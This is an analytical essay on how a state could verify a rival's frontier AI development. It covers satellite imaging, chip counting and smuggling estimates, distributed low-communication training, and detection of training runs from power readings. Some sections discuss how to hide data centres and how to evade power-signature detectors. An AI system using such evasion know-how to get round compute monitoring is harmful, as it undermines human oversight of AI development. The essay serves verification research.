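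Some independent evidence comes from nuclear monitoring. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) describes an experiment in which analysts combined thermal and ordinary satellite images with other open sources. They concluded that a North Korean reactor thought to be dormant was probably operating. Reactors and data centres both release a lot of heat, so the method should work to some extent for data centres, though a data centre is harder to single out because harmless facilities nearby can look just like it.

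Drones can get much closer. In March 2026 the company SynMax flew one with a thermal camera over a planned 300-megawatt data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, because it suspected the project was behind schedule (SynMax, *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026). A declaring state couldn't count on doing this over a rival's territory.

Snow can also sometimes show whether chillers are running. In December 2025, it had settled in the fan openings of some chillers at Zhangbei. Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were off, since warm air would have melted the snow.

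A state monitoring a red line would use thermal images mainly to establish when a site started running, and so roughly when a training run could have begun. The images might also show that a supposedly abandoned site was in use. But they reveal little about what work the site is doing.

### What images cannot show

In late 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because they rarely showed how many chips a site had, what type they were or how much power they used. FAS replied that analysts can still use images to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity, and that pictures taken before a hall's roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

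Heim and Pilz have proved wrong about power. Epoch AI's hub opened about a year later, and its estimates are usually good enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a 300-megawatt one. They were right about chips, though. A few owners, such as xAI, have disclosed what they installed, but most of the hub's chip figures depend on assumptions about what each company buys. Those assumptions are weakest for a rival with secret suppliers, the case in which a declaring state would most need them.

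Scher and Thiergart doubted that satellites could distinguish AI data centres from others. That now seems too pessimistic for the largest sites, because few other buildings need so much cooling for their size, but it is still fair for smaller ones.

Images also don't show who uses the chips. Cloud companies often keep their customers secret, and even for Google's own site in Omaha, Epoch AI labels as speculative its guess that Google DeepMind is the user.

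They also do not reveal what the chips are doing. By the same arithmetic, Colossus 2 could carry out the example training run in about a day and a half. It could then switch to running more than 400,000 copies of the finished model, at a tenth of the theoretical rate, and satellite images would show the same fans turning throughout.

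## Hidden data centres and unaccounted chips

Satellites can track the largest data centres fairly well because their owners build them in the open. A rival preparing a bid for superintelligence might use smaller buildings or hide a large one. The declaring state would then be looking for undeclared compute, meaning AI chips whose existence or use the owner conceals. It can search for the buildings, or it can count the chips that factories have produced and try to trace them.

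### How the signs fade as sites get smaller

Koopmanschap and Barten assessed data centres of four sizes, assuming at first that nobody is hiding them. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a training run that took ten weeks on 25,000 H100s.

| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling equipment | What else looks similar | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 | Very large arrays | Other large data centres, heavy industry | 2.5 weeks |
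| 10,000 | About 10 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Several hundred to 1,300 data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines | 25 weeks |
| 1,000 | About 1 | Air-cooled chillers | Up to 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and cold stores | Nearly 5 years |
| 100 | About 0.1 | Ordinary air conditioners | Millions of businesses | 48 years |

A site with fewer than about 10,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need the cooling towers that make larger sites recognisable from space. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the kind of air conditioner that would cool it. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but these don't help much if the building has no distinctive features.

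Electricity records have the same weakness. AI chips usually run day and night, so a data centre's demand is nearly flat, while most shops and offices use much less power at night. But smelters, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses also have flat demand. A power company would notice a customer drawing 10 megawatts but could not tell that the customer was running AI, and it would have no reason to notice one drawing 100 kilowatts. A declaring state would also need cooperation from the rival's power companies, or spies inside them. If it could get the records, they would complement satellite images well, because a building that looks ordinary may use a suspicious amount of power.

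Other sensors are less promising for a search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, so intercepting outside communications reveals little of it. Seismic and acoustic instruments can detect the vibration of compressors and fans only from nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion about one building, much like the magnetic sensors that Habib considered for centrifuge plants.

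These limits mostly concern how small a heat source observers can recognise, so what they mean for computing depends on the chips. At the ratio of computing to power that Epoch AI assumes for Alibaba's Zhangbei site, 10 megawatts would power only 1,900 H100-equivalents, while at the ratio for Stargate Abilene it would power 12,400. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart cite a trend of about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. If that continues for three years, a 10-megawatt site with the best chips could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents and look no different from outside.

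### If the rival is hiding the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively concealing them, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The range is a judgement rather than a measurement, and they say concealment needs much more study.

A cluster in this range would be powerful but well short of today's frontier. According to Epoch AI, the largest known data centre in September 2024 was xAI's first Colossus, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 now has about eleven times as many. A rival with one hidden site at the top of the range would have roughly what the leading company had two years ago.

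How much a hidden data centre matters depends on where the declaring state has drawn its line. If the line is a training run larger than any so far, a single hidden site would probably be too slow to complete one. A line at automated AI research is more vulnerable, because the rival could train a model openly and then run it at a hidden site. On the earlier inference assumptions, 10,000 H100s could run 4,000 copies of a large model, and 100,000 could run 40,000.

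### Underwater and underground sites

A state might try to hide a data centre under the sea, and the technology exists on a small scale. Microsoft kept 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kilowatts. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate that an underwater data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed.

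Power and cooling would be manageable for an underwater cluster, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common repairs, such as reseating a connector or cleaning an optical fibre, must be done by hand. An underwater cluster would therefore need a lot of spare equipment to keep running, and only a rich state that cared more about secrecy than cost would have reason to build one.

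Once such a cluster was running, it could be very hard to find:

- **Heat.** In calm, enclosed water such as a lake, the surface might warm by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, which thermal satellites could detect. In most open coastal water the warming would be smaller than the natural variation.
- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. Teague and colleagues estimate that a listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the rival's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so hearing it would not prove much.
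- **Sonar.** A small underwater vehicle could produce a clear image of the pods, but an alert state would probably notice it. Regular surveys would need the rival's consent.

The construction would be much easier to detect. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and satellites already watch many of the shipyards. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster would need. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so. Later repair visits would give observers more chances. Teague and colleagues point out that observers would miss these signs if the work was finished before they started watching, or if it resembled ordinary commercial activity.

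They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings more likely than underwater ones, mainly because technicians can get to the equipment. Digging or building on land may also look like ordinary civil engineering, so watching for construction is less useful there than at sea. However, a finished site may be easier to detect on land than on the seabed.

Heat is the main reason to think a large data centre would be hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site with 100,000 H100s must shed about 130 megawatts. Carrying that heat away in water that warms by 10 °C would take about three tonnes of water a second. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and Western intelligence agencies still found it, although a centrifuge plant needs only a small fraction of that power. But a site with 10,000 chips would need only a tenth of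 the cooling. And because Fordow was discovered, we cannot infer from it how many other underground sites have gone undetected.

### Counting the chips

The other approach starts at the factory. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory that supply them with data. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that very few companies can make these parts. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the advanced logic and does most of the packaging that joins it to the memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon.

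Because there are so few suppliers, outsiders can estimate total production quite well. Epoch AI estimates how many logic wafers and how much packaging and memory each leading chip designer uses every quarter. Anyone who doubts a company's sales figures can check them against these estimates.

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently measured in H100-equivalents. Of these, 15.7 million (78%) belong to a known company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners, not broken down by company, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

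A million H100-equivalents would nearly match Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, so this limit is not very reassuring by itself. It is more useful combined with the physical evidence. If a rival can't hide more than 100,000 H100-equivalents at one site, hiding a million would take at least ten sites, or a hundred sites of 10,000 each. Each additional site means more builders, deliveries and employees for the rival to conceal.

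### How firm the count is

The figures for chips "traced to an owner" are estimates based on financial data rather than physical checks. Epoch AI starts with chip companies' revenue and divides it among customers, using analysts' reports and disclosures such as Nvidia's statement that its five largest customers account for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which inflated that category by about a million H100-equivalents. The error was as large as the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten were trying to limit. If their figures predate the correction, the mixed remainder is nearer 2.4 million than 3.36 million.

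Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership rather than use and has no breakdown by location. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub locates only about half of the world's operating capacity, so a lot of computing with a known owner has not been located. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also leaves out smaller chip designers, covering only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing.

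The total of 20.2 million is well out of date. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship chips worth 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei another 880,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Google's chip partner Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter, twice as many as in the second. Adding these figures to the earlier total gives roughly 47 million by the end of the year. A million missing chips was 5% of the old total. If analysts still can't account for 5%, up to about 2.3 million chips could be hidden.

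### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the best-documented way for chips to go missing. The United States has banned the export of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have supplied them anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and roughly equal to xAI's capacity at the time.

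Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started from the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips described in indictments and press investigations. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, though the share could be from 10% to 80%, and reached a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, and gave a median of 700,000.

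The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but they share some of their evidence. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch AI's figure of 169,000. Epoch AI modelled its grey-market method on the one CNAS used, so the CNAS estimate is not a fully independent check either.

Two large cases show how chips can go unaccounted for. American prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not yet ruled on most such allegations when Epoch AI published its estimate of smuggled chips. Inspections by the manufacturer do not always help. One order of 2,400 chips was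 large enough to require a visit from Nvidia, but Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled.

Customs records provide another kind of evidence, because the exporting and importing countries both record the same shipment. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't show who received the servers. The analysis appeared in September 2026, between nine months and more than two years after the shipments. That is soon enough to correct an estimate of a rival's total stock, but probably too late to interrupt a particular project.

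Most smuggled chips are probably not in a secret government cluster. One seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which suggests many ordinary buyers. But outside observers lose track of the chips at the border, so they can't tell whether the chips are scattered among hundreds of companies or a government has quietly collected them.

### Chips that China makes itself

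Tracking exports does not cover chips that never cross a border. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, which agrees with the company's own expectations as reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so they amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

Epoch AI reached this figure by counting memory, the part in shortest supply. It attributes 750,000 chips to a model that uses an easier-to-make type of memory, and 430,000 to foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei had already bought or smuggled. Chinese manufacturers could supply enough high-bandwidth memory for another 240,000, and newly smuggled memory would account for the remaining 80,000. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's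 until 2028.

That share could still matter, because 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 230,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two sites at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range every year. American officials would also know less about Huawei's chips than about Nvidia's. Epoch AI has seen no evidence of significant Huawei sales abroad, so it attributes all of the company's chips to Chinese customers as a group and does not divide them among individual buyers.

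Adding the Chinese chips traced by the end of 2025, the median estimate of smuggling and Huawei's expected output for 2026 gives about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, excluding any legal imports in 2026. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two other estimates of China's total. The estimate based on supply is 2.7 million and includes Western cloud services that Chinese companies rent. The estimate based on the work Chinese companies need to do is 2.8 million, though its author admits to a good deal of guesswork. Much less is known about where the chips are. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat published counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

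For a red line aimed at China, a million missing chips may be the wrong limit on the size of a secret cluster, because the Chinese government could order a company to hand over chips that analysts had already traced to it. The limit depends on how many chips the government could take from known owners without anyone noticing, which sales counts cannot measure.

### Watching buildings or watching chips

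Hendrycks and Khoja think that a rival could not easily hide its frontier computing, because the data centres are too large and hot. Scher and Thiergart think that governments should mainly track chips instead. They give three reasons:

- A state could probably hide a data centre with 5,000 AI chips. It would use about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips.
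- Most data centres have nothing to do with AI, which accounted for less than a fifth of their electricity use when Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024. Some hold classified government systems that no state would want to open to inspectors.
- Fewer than 20 factories are necessary for making AI chips, so there are far fewer places to watch.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the largest sites. A million-chip data centre needs about a gigawatt, and nothing in the evidence suggests that a state could hide one for long. Their argument is much weaker for sites a tenth of that size or smaller, and it would fail if a rival could use many small sites for one training run. In that case, searching for buildings would not be enough, because the declaring state would need to know about chips in ordinary-looking ones.

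But Scher and Thiergart were writing about an agreement in which both sides accept monitoring. A state that has only declared a red line can't put inspectors in its rival's factories. The United States is still in a fairly good position, because Nvidia is American and TSMC, ASML and the main memory makers are in the United States or friendly countries. It could require them to keep much better records than those under which hundreds of thousands of chips went missing. It has no such influence over Huawei's suppliers in China. If China declared the red line, it would have the same difficulty with Nvidia's records.

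Even an agreement would rely heavily on tracking chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that nobody keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. That limit is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site satellites can reliably recognise. Under the proposal, governments would find existing chips through supply records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, inspections and whistleblowers, and then track every new chip from the factory.

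Tracking new chips would stop the number of missing chips from growing, though it would not reveal those already missing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a fixed hidden stock would soon be a small part of the world's total. A million H100-equivalents was 5% of the stock when Koopmanschap and Barten counted it and is about 2% now. Each year of delay, and each year in which China makes more of its own chips, adds to the number that governments would have to find later.

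## Training spread over many sites

A rival that can hide only small data centres could still make a serious bid for superintelligence if it could combine them to train one model. Until recently this was impractical, because the sites would have spent nearly all their time waiting for data from one another. Newer training methods need far less communication, and several groups have used them to train models over the internet.

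### Why chips normally sit close together

A model learns from its training text in batches. For each batch, the chips calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. To go faster, developers give identical copies of the model to many groups of chips, and each group calculates a gradient from its part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same adjustment before starting the next batch. A gradient is about as large as the model, and a big training run can have hundreds of thousands of these steps.

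A frontier model is also too big for one chip, so each group divides its copy among many chips, which exchange intermediate results several times within a step. According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same data centre exchange tens. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, about a thousandth as much as the links between servers. Every group must finish a step before any group can start the next, so one slow connection delays the whole run.

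### How low-communication training works

Many methods for training over slow connections build on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500.
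3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with, which shows how far its training has moved the model.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. They treat the average as a gradient and use it to update the original model. This outer update also carries forward part of the previous one, which works much better than simply averaging the copies.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins again.

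In the original experiments, eight groups of chips trained a model as well as the ordinary method did, with 500 times less communication. The main drawback is that the copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them wastes some of the work. The waste grows with the number of sites.

Later versions reduced the communication further. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) exchanges one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training. Developers also compress the differences by rounding each number to 4 bits instead of 32, or sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for sites to wait for one another. A central computer merges updates from whichever sites are ready, and a site that breaks down can rejoin later.

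Avraham and colleagues instead had each computer hold only some of the model's layers and pass its results, compressed about a hundredfold, to the next. This lets small computers train a model that none of them could hold alone.

### The arithmetic for one model

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. It has 671 billion parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 235,000 steps. If sites exchange full gradients, each exchange takes

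2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ connection speed,

where the 2 allows for sending and receiving. With 32-bit numbers and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, one exchange would take more than eight days, and the whole run would take over 5,000 years.

If the sites exchange 4-bit numbers every 500 steps, they send 4,000 times less data. Total communication time falls to about 16 months on the home connection, and from 320 years to 29 days on a connection of one gigabit a second. The sites could send much of the data while their chips were still computing. Bandwidth alone would therefore not stop a well-funded group, although the evidence that training works with 500 steps between exchanges comes from much smaller models.

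### The largest runs so far

The largest completed public run is probably Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which used up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections. The final model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. That is a good result for the method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, and better training data may explain part of the difference.

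Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped training it after two days to save money. Cruz describes it in *Orion-100B* as a test of the system rather than a finished model. The table compares these runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect, and Pluralis-8B, which Avraham and colleagues trained mostly on consumer graphics cards. The computation figures are calculated at six operations per parameter per token.

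| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Computers | Computation (FLOP) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 participants | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors over 40 days | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% as efficient as a central cluster |
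| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in five American data centres | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | About 65% as fast as chips in one place |

The efficiency figures measure different things. The first two measure how much time the chips spent computing, but not how much of that work was wasted because the copies drifted apart.

Large laboratories have faster connections. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Both used the ordinary method, in which the sites exchange data after every training step.

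Google has also tried its low-communication method over a longer distance. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions on connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than ordinary training would have been on the same connections. The run was about as fast as one in a single data centre. In July 2026, *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described this work as research.

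### How far public networks could grow

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest frontier models. The computation used in the largest internet runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years.

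Epoch AI expects the methods for training across many sites to work at frontier scale, but doesn't expect the groups using them to gather enough chips this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have done a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough for a model like GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, a sum that would pay for an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

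This is only partly reassuring for a declaring state. Epoch AI was writing about volunteers and small companies, which have to persuade others to contribute chips. A government could buy chips or take them from its own companies, so its main problem would be doing this in secret.

### Linked campuses stay visible

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters from communities that pool chips over the internet. A red line must also account for a third possibility, a government network of small hidden sites.

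Companies can link large sites without using DiLoCo. Epoch AI describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run on 23 sites across the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each step would take about five seconds, and exchanging gradients between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. That would require connections with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and the run would take at most 5% longer than on one campus.

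Spreading a run in this way would do little to hide it. The smallest site would use 300 megawatts, about 30 times the level at which sites start to become hard to detect by satellite, and crews would have to lay the fibre, probably alongside major roads. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get enough power, because more sites mean more permits, more equipment that can fail and more complicated software. But a state that limited the size of each data centre would have to count linked sites together, or a rival could stay under the limit by building several.

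### What changes when the sites are small

Some authors think distributed training could make this kind of monitoring useless. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that low-communication methods make each site's power and bandwidth use indistinguishable from that of non-AI computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the physical signs of frontier training could fade within a decade. It also notes that a run split among several providers is hard to detect unless the providers share information. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the problem as less serious, partly because chips normally have to communicate frequently.

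The pessimists are right about buildings and power, but some other signatures become stronger.

| Signature | A few linked campuses | Many small sites |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and cooling | Still easy to recognise at each site | Easily mistaken for other buildings below about 10 megawatts |
| Power | Large new demand in several places | Little at each site, but more in total for the same result |
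| Network traffic | Enormous, over new dedicated fibre | Modest and encrypted, over ordinary connections |
| Chips | Large orders by known companies | More chips or more time for the same result |
| People | Builders and staff at a few large sites | Installers, technicians and suppliers at every site |

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who uses many sites, each too small to fall under proposed reporting rules. The developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training runs, but costs rose steeply for the largest runs. The simulation extrapolates far beyond its largest real test case, Covenant-72B, which used about a hundredth of the computation of some simulated runs.

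Using more sites also makes a project harder to keep secret. If each site independently has a 2% chance of being exposed during the project, the chance that at least one is exposed is 18% with ten sites and 87% with a hundred. Rahman notes that inspecting a single site could reveal the rest of the network. But he expects whistleblower programmes to work poorly against states, because a programme in one country can't easily reach insiders in another. He rates tracking chips and inspecting suspicious sites as moderately effective, and monitoring internet traffic as nearly useless.

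Finding one site would not necessarily let the declaring state stop the run, either. Douillard, Rush and colleagues designed their system to survive hardware failures, which would also help it survive sabotage. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Split into eight independent groups, the chips still did 88% of the useful work possible without failures, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop broken chips. Disabling one of eight equal sites would remove only an eighth of the computing power. To stop the run, the declaring state might have to find and attack most of the sites, or the computer that coordinates them.

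### How large a hidden run could be

The time penalty makes the largest hidden runs much less practical. Epoch AI estimates from experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computation. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as one site to get the same result.

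The next table applies this rule to hidden sites with 10,000 H100s each, close to the smallest size that satellites can recognise. It assumes that the chips run at 40% of their nominal speed, as in the earlier example, and that communication causes no further delay. Grok 4, an xAI model from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, today's would use about ten times as much.

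| Training run | One site | Ten sites | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example (6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 25 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 days |
| Grok 4 | 4 years | 33 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 40 years | 6 years | 1 year |

Rahman calculates that, at current rates of progress, a training run longer than about four and a half months is not worth starting, because a developer who waited could overtake it with better chips, better methods and more money. By that standard, ten hidden sites could train the example model but not Grok 4. Even a hundred sites, with a million chips between them, would be too slow for a run at today's frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten expected roughly that many chips to remain untraced worldwide.

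These times are rough estimates. The penalty for ten sites may be too high, since Douillard, Rush and colleagues found little difference from ordinary training when they trained a nine-billion-parameter model in eight groups. It scored 68.0% on text tests, against 67.8% with ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests, against 56.2%. But a smaller model did slightly worse with 16 groups, and nobody has published a run with a hundred large sites.

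On this evidence, a state might be able to secretly train a model a year or two behind the frontier, but an attempt at superintelligence that needed the largest training runs would probably have to use visible data centres. In three years, more efficient chips would let the same small buildings do perhaps five times as much computation, but frontier runs would be 125 times as large if they grew fivefold a year.

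### Work that is easier to distribute

The later stages of training are easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at problems, most of the computing is inference, which generates the attempts. Each site can do this independently, then send its results to a smaller group of chips that updates the model. For INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, Prime Intellect used four times as much computing power to generate attempts as to update the model, according to Epoch AI.

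AI agents doing research don't need to exchange gradients. *Beyond Training* points out that many small inference sites could together match a large one without any being big enough to detect. A hundred sites with 1,000 H100s each could run as many copies of a model as one site with 100,000. This makes it easier for a rival to train a model openly and then use it for research in secret. Limits on large training runs would stop this only if they kept the rival from training a model capable of the research.

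## Telling what a data centre is computing

Even if the declaring state knows where all of a rival's largest data centres are, it can't tell from satellite images whether the chips inside are serving customers, training a model or doing AI research. Researchers have begun to test whether the chips' power use shows what they are doing.

### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of a training run, all the chips calculate gradients at the same time, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange them, which takes less. A large run repeats this cycle about once a second, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses published measurements in which the calculating phase fills 55–80% of each cycle and the draw drops by about 30% during the exchange. For chips drawing 100 megawatts, the draw would fall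 and recover by about 30 megawatts roughly once a second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem.

Serving customers lacks the regular power rhythm of training. Requests arrive at random and differ in length, and the software keeps adding new ones to the batch as it finishes others. Reading a prompt takes a short burst of power, while writing the answer takes less. Fluctuations in separate servers also tend to partly cancel out. If 10,000 servers fluctuate independently, the total swing in power is only about 100 times that of one server (the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 times if they rise and fall in step.

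### Detecting a training run with a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that picks out this rhythm in the readings of a single meter on a data centre's power supply. It works in four steps:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second.
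3. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest total strength after a penalty for every jump between frequencies.
4. Raise an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of innocent recordings exceed.

The search allows for gradual changes in rhythm because real training runs speed up and slow down, for example when a chip overheats. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs, but only 23% when the rhythm wandered by 0.4 cycles a second. The new detector found all the runs with that much variation, and at least 96% at every level simulated, when the operator was not trying to hide.

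A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second smooths out most of the cycle and lowers the detection rate to 32%. Ordinary billing meters typically record a total every 15 or 30 minutes, so a power company's records would be no use for this.

With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a compliant data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined a whole day's results into one judgement, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

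They then tried eight ways of hiding a run. Most made little difference. The most effective one concealed training in 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 44% of runs hidden this way within an hour and 87% within a day. The verifier (the state or agency doing the checking) would have caught almost none of the rest by watching for longer.

Hiding also took more computation. In small-scale training, the most effective method needed 93% more to reach the same result. Another version needed 267% more, and the combined test detected every run that used it within six hours. If the same increases applied to the earlier example, in which 25,000 H100s train a model in ten weeks, the run would take 19 or 37 weeks. Rahman estimates that a training run is not worth starting if it would take more than four and a half months, which is close to 19 weeks. But these increases were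 measured on a model with 30 million parameters, and nobody has measured them at the frontier.

The bigger weakness is that the power readings came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre. The training part of the model rests on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the serving part themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. Some innocent work may also look more like training than they assumed, because servers that only read prompts, or that run a large batch of test questions overnight, can repeat a similar cycle. Someone would therefore still have to investigate an alarm, since it shows only that the load has a steady rhythm.

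If the simulated rates held up, though, the detector would be far more informative than the hypothetical signal in the earlier example, which raised the chance of a bid from 5% to 30%. Suppose an operator declares that a data centre only serves customers, and analysts think there is a 5% chance that it is secretly training a large model. An alarm from the full-day test would raise that chance to 98%, and a day without an alarm would lower it to 0.7%, even if the operator used the best hiding method.

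### Sensors closer to the chips

A meter on the main supply measures thousands of chips at once, whereas a probe on one chip's power cable picks up much finer detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped such a probe around the cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models left out of its training data. The easiest thing to recognise was the update to the model's parameters at the end of a training step, which never happens during inference.

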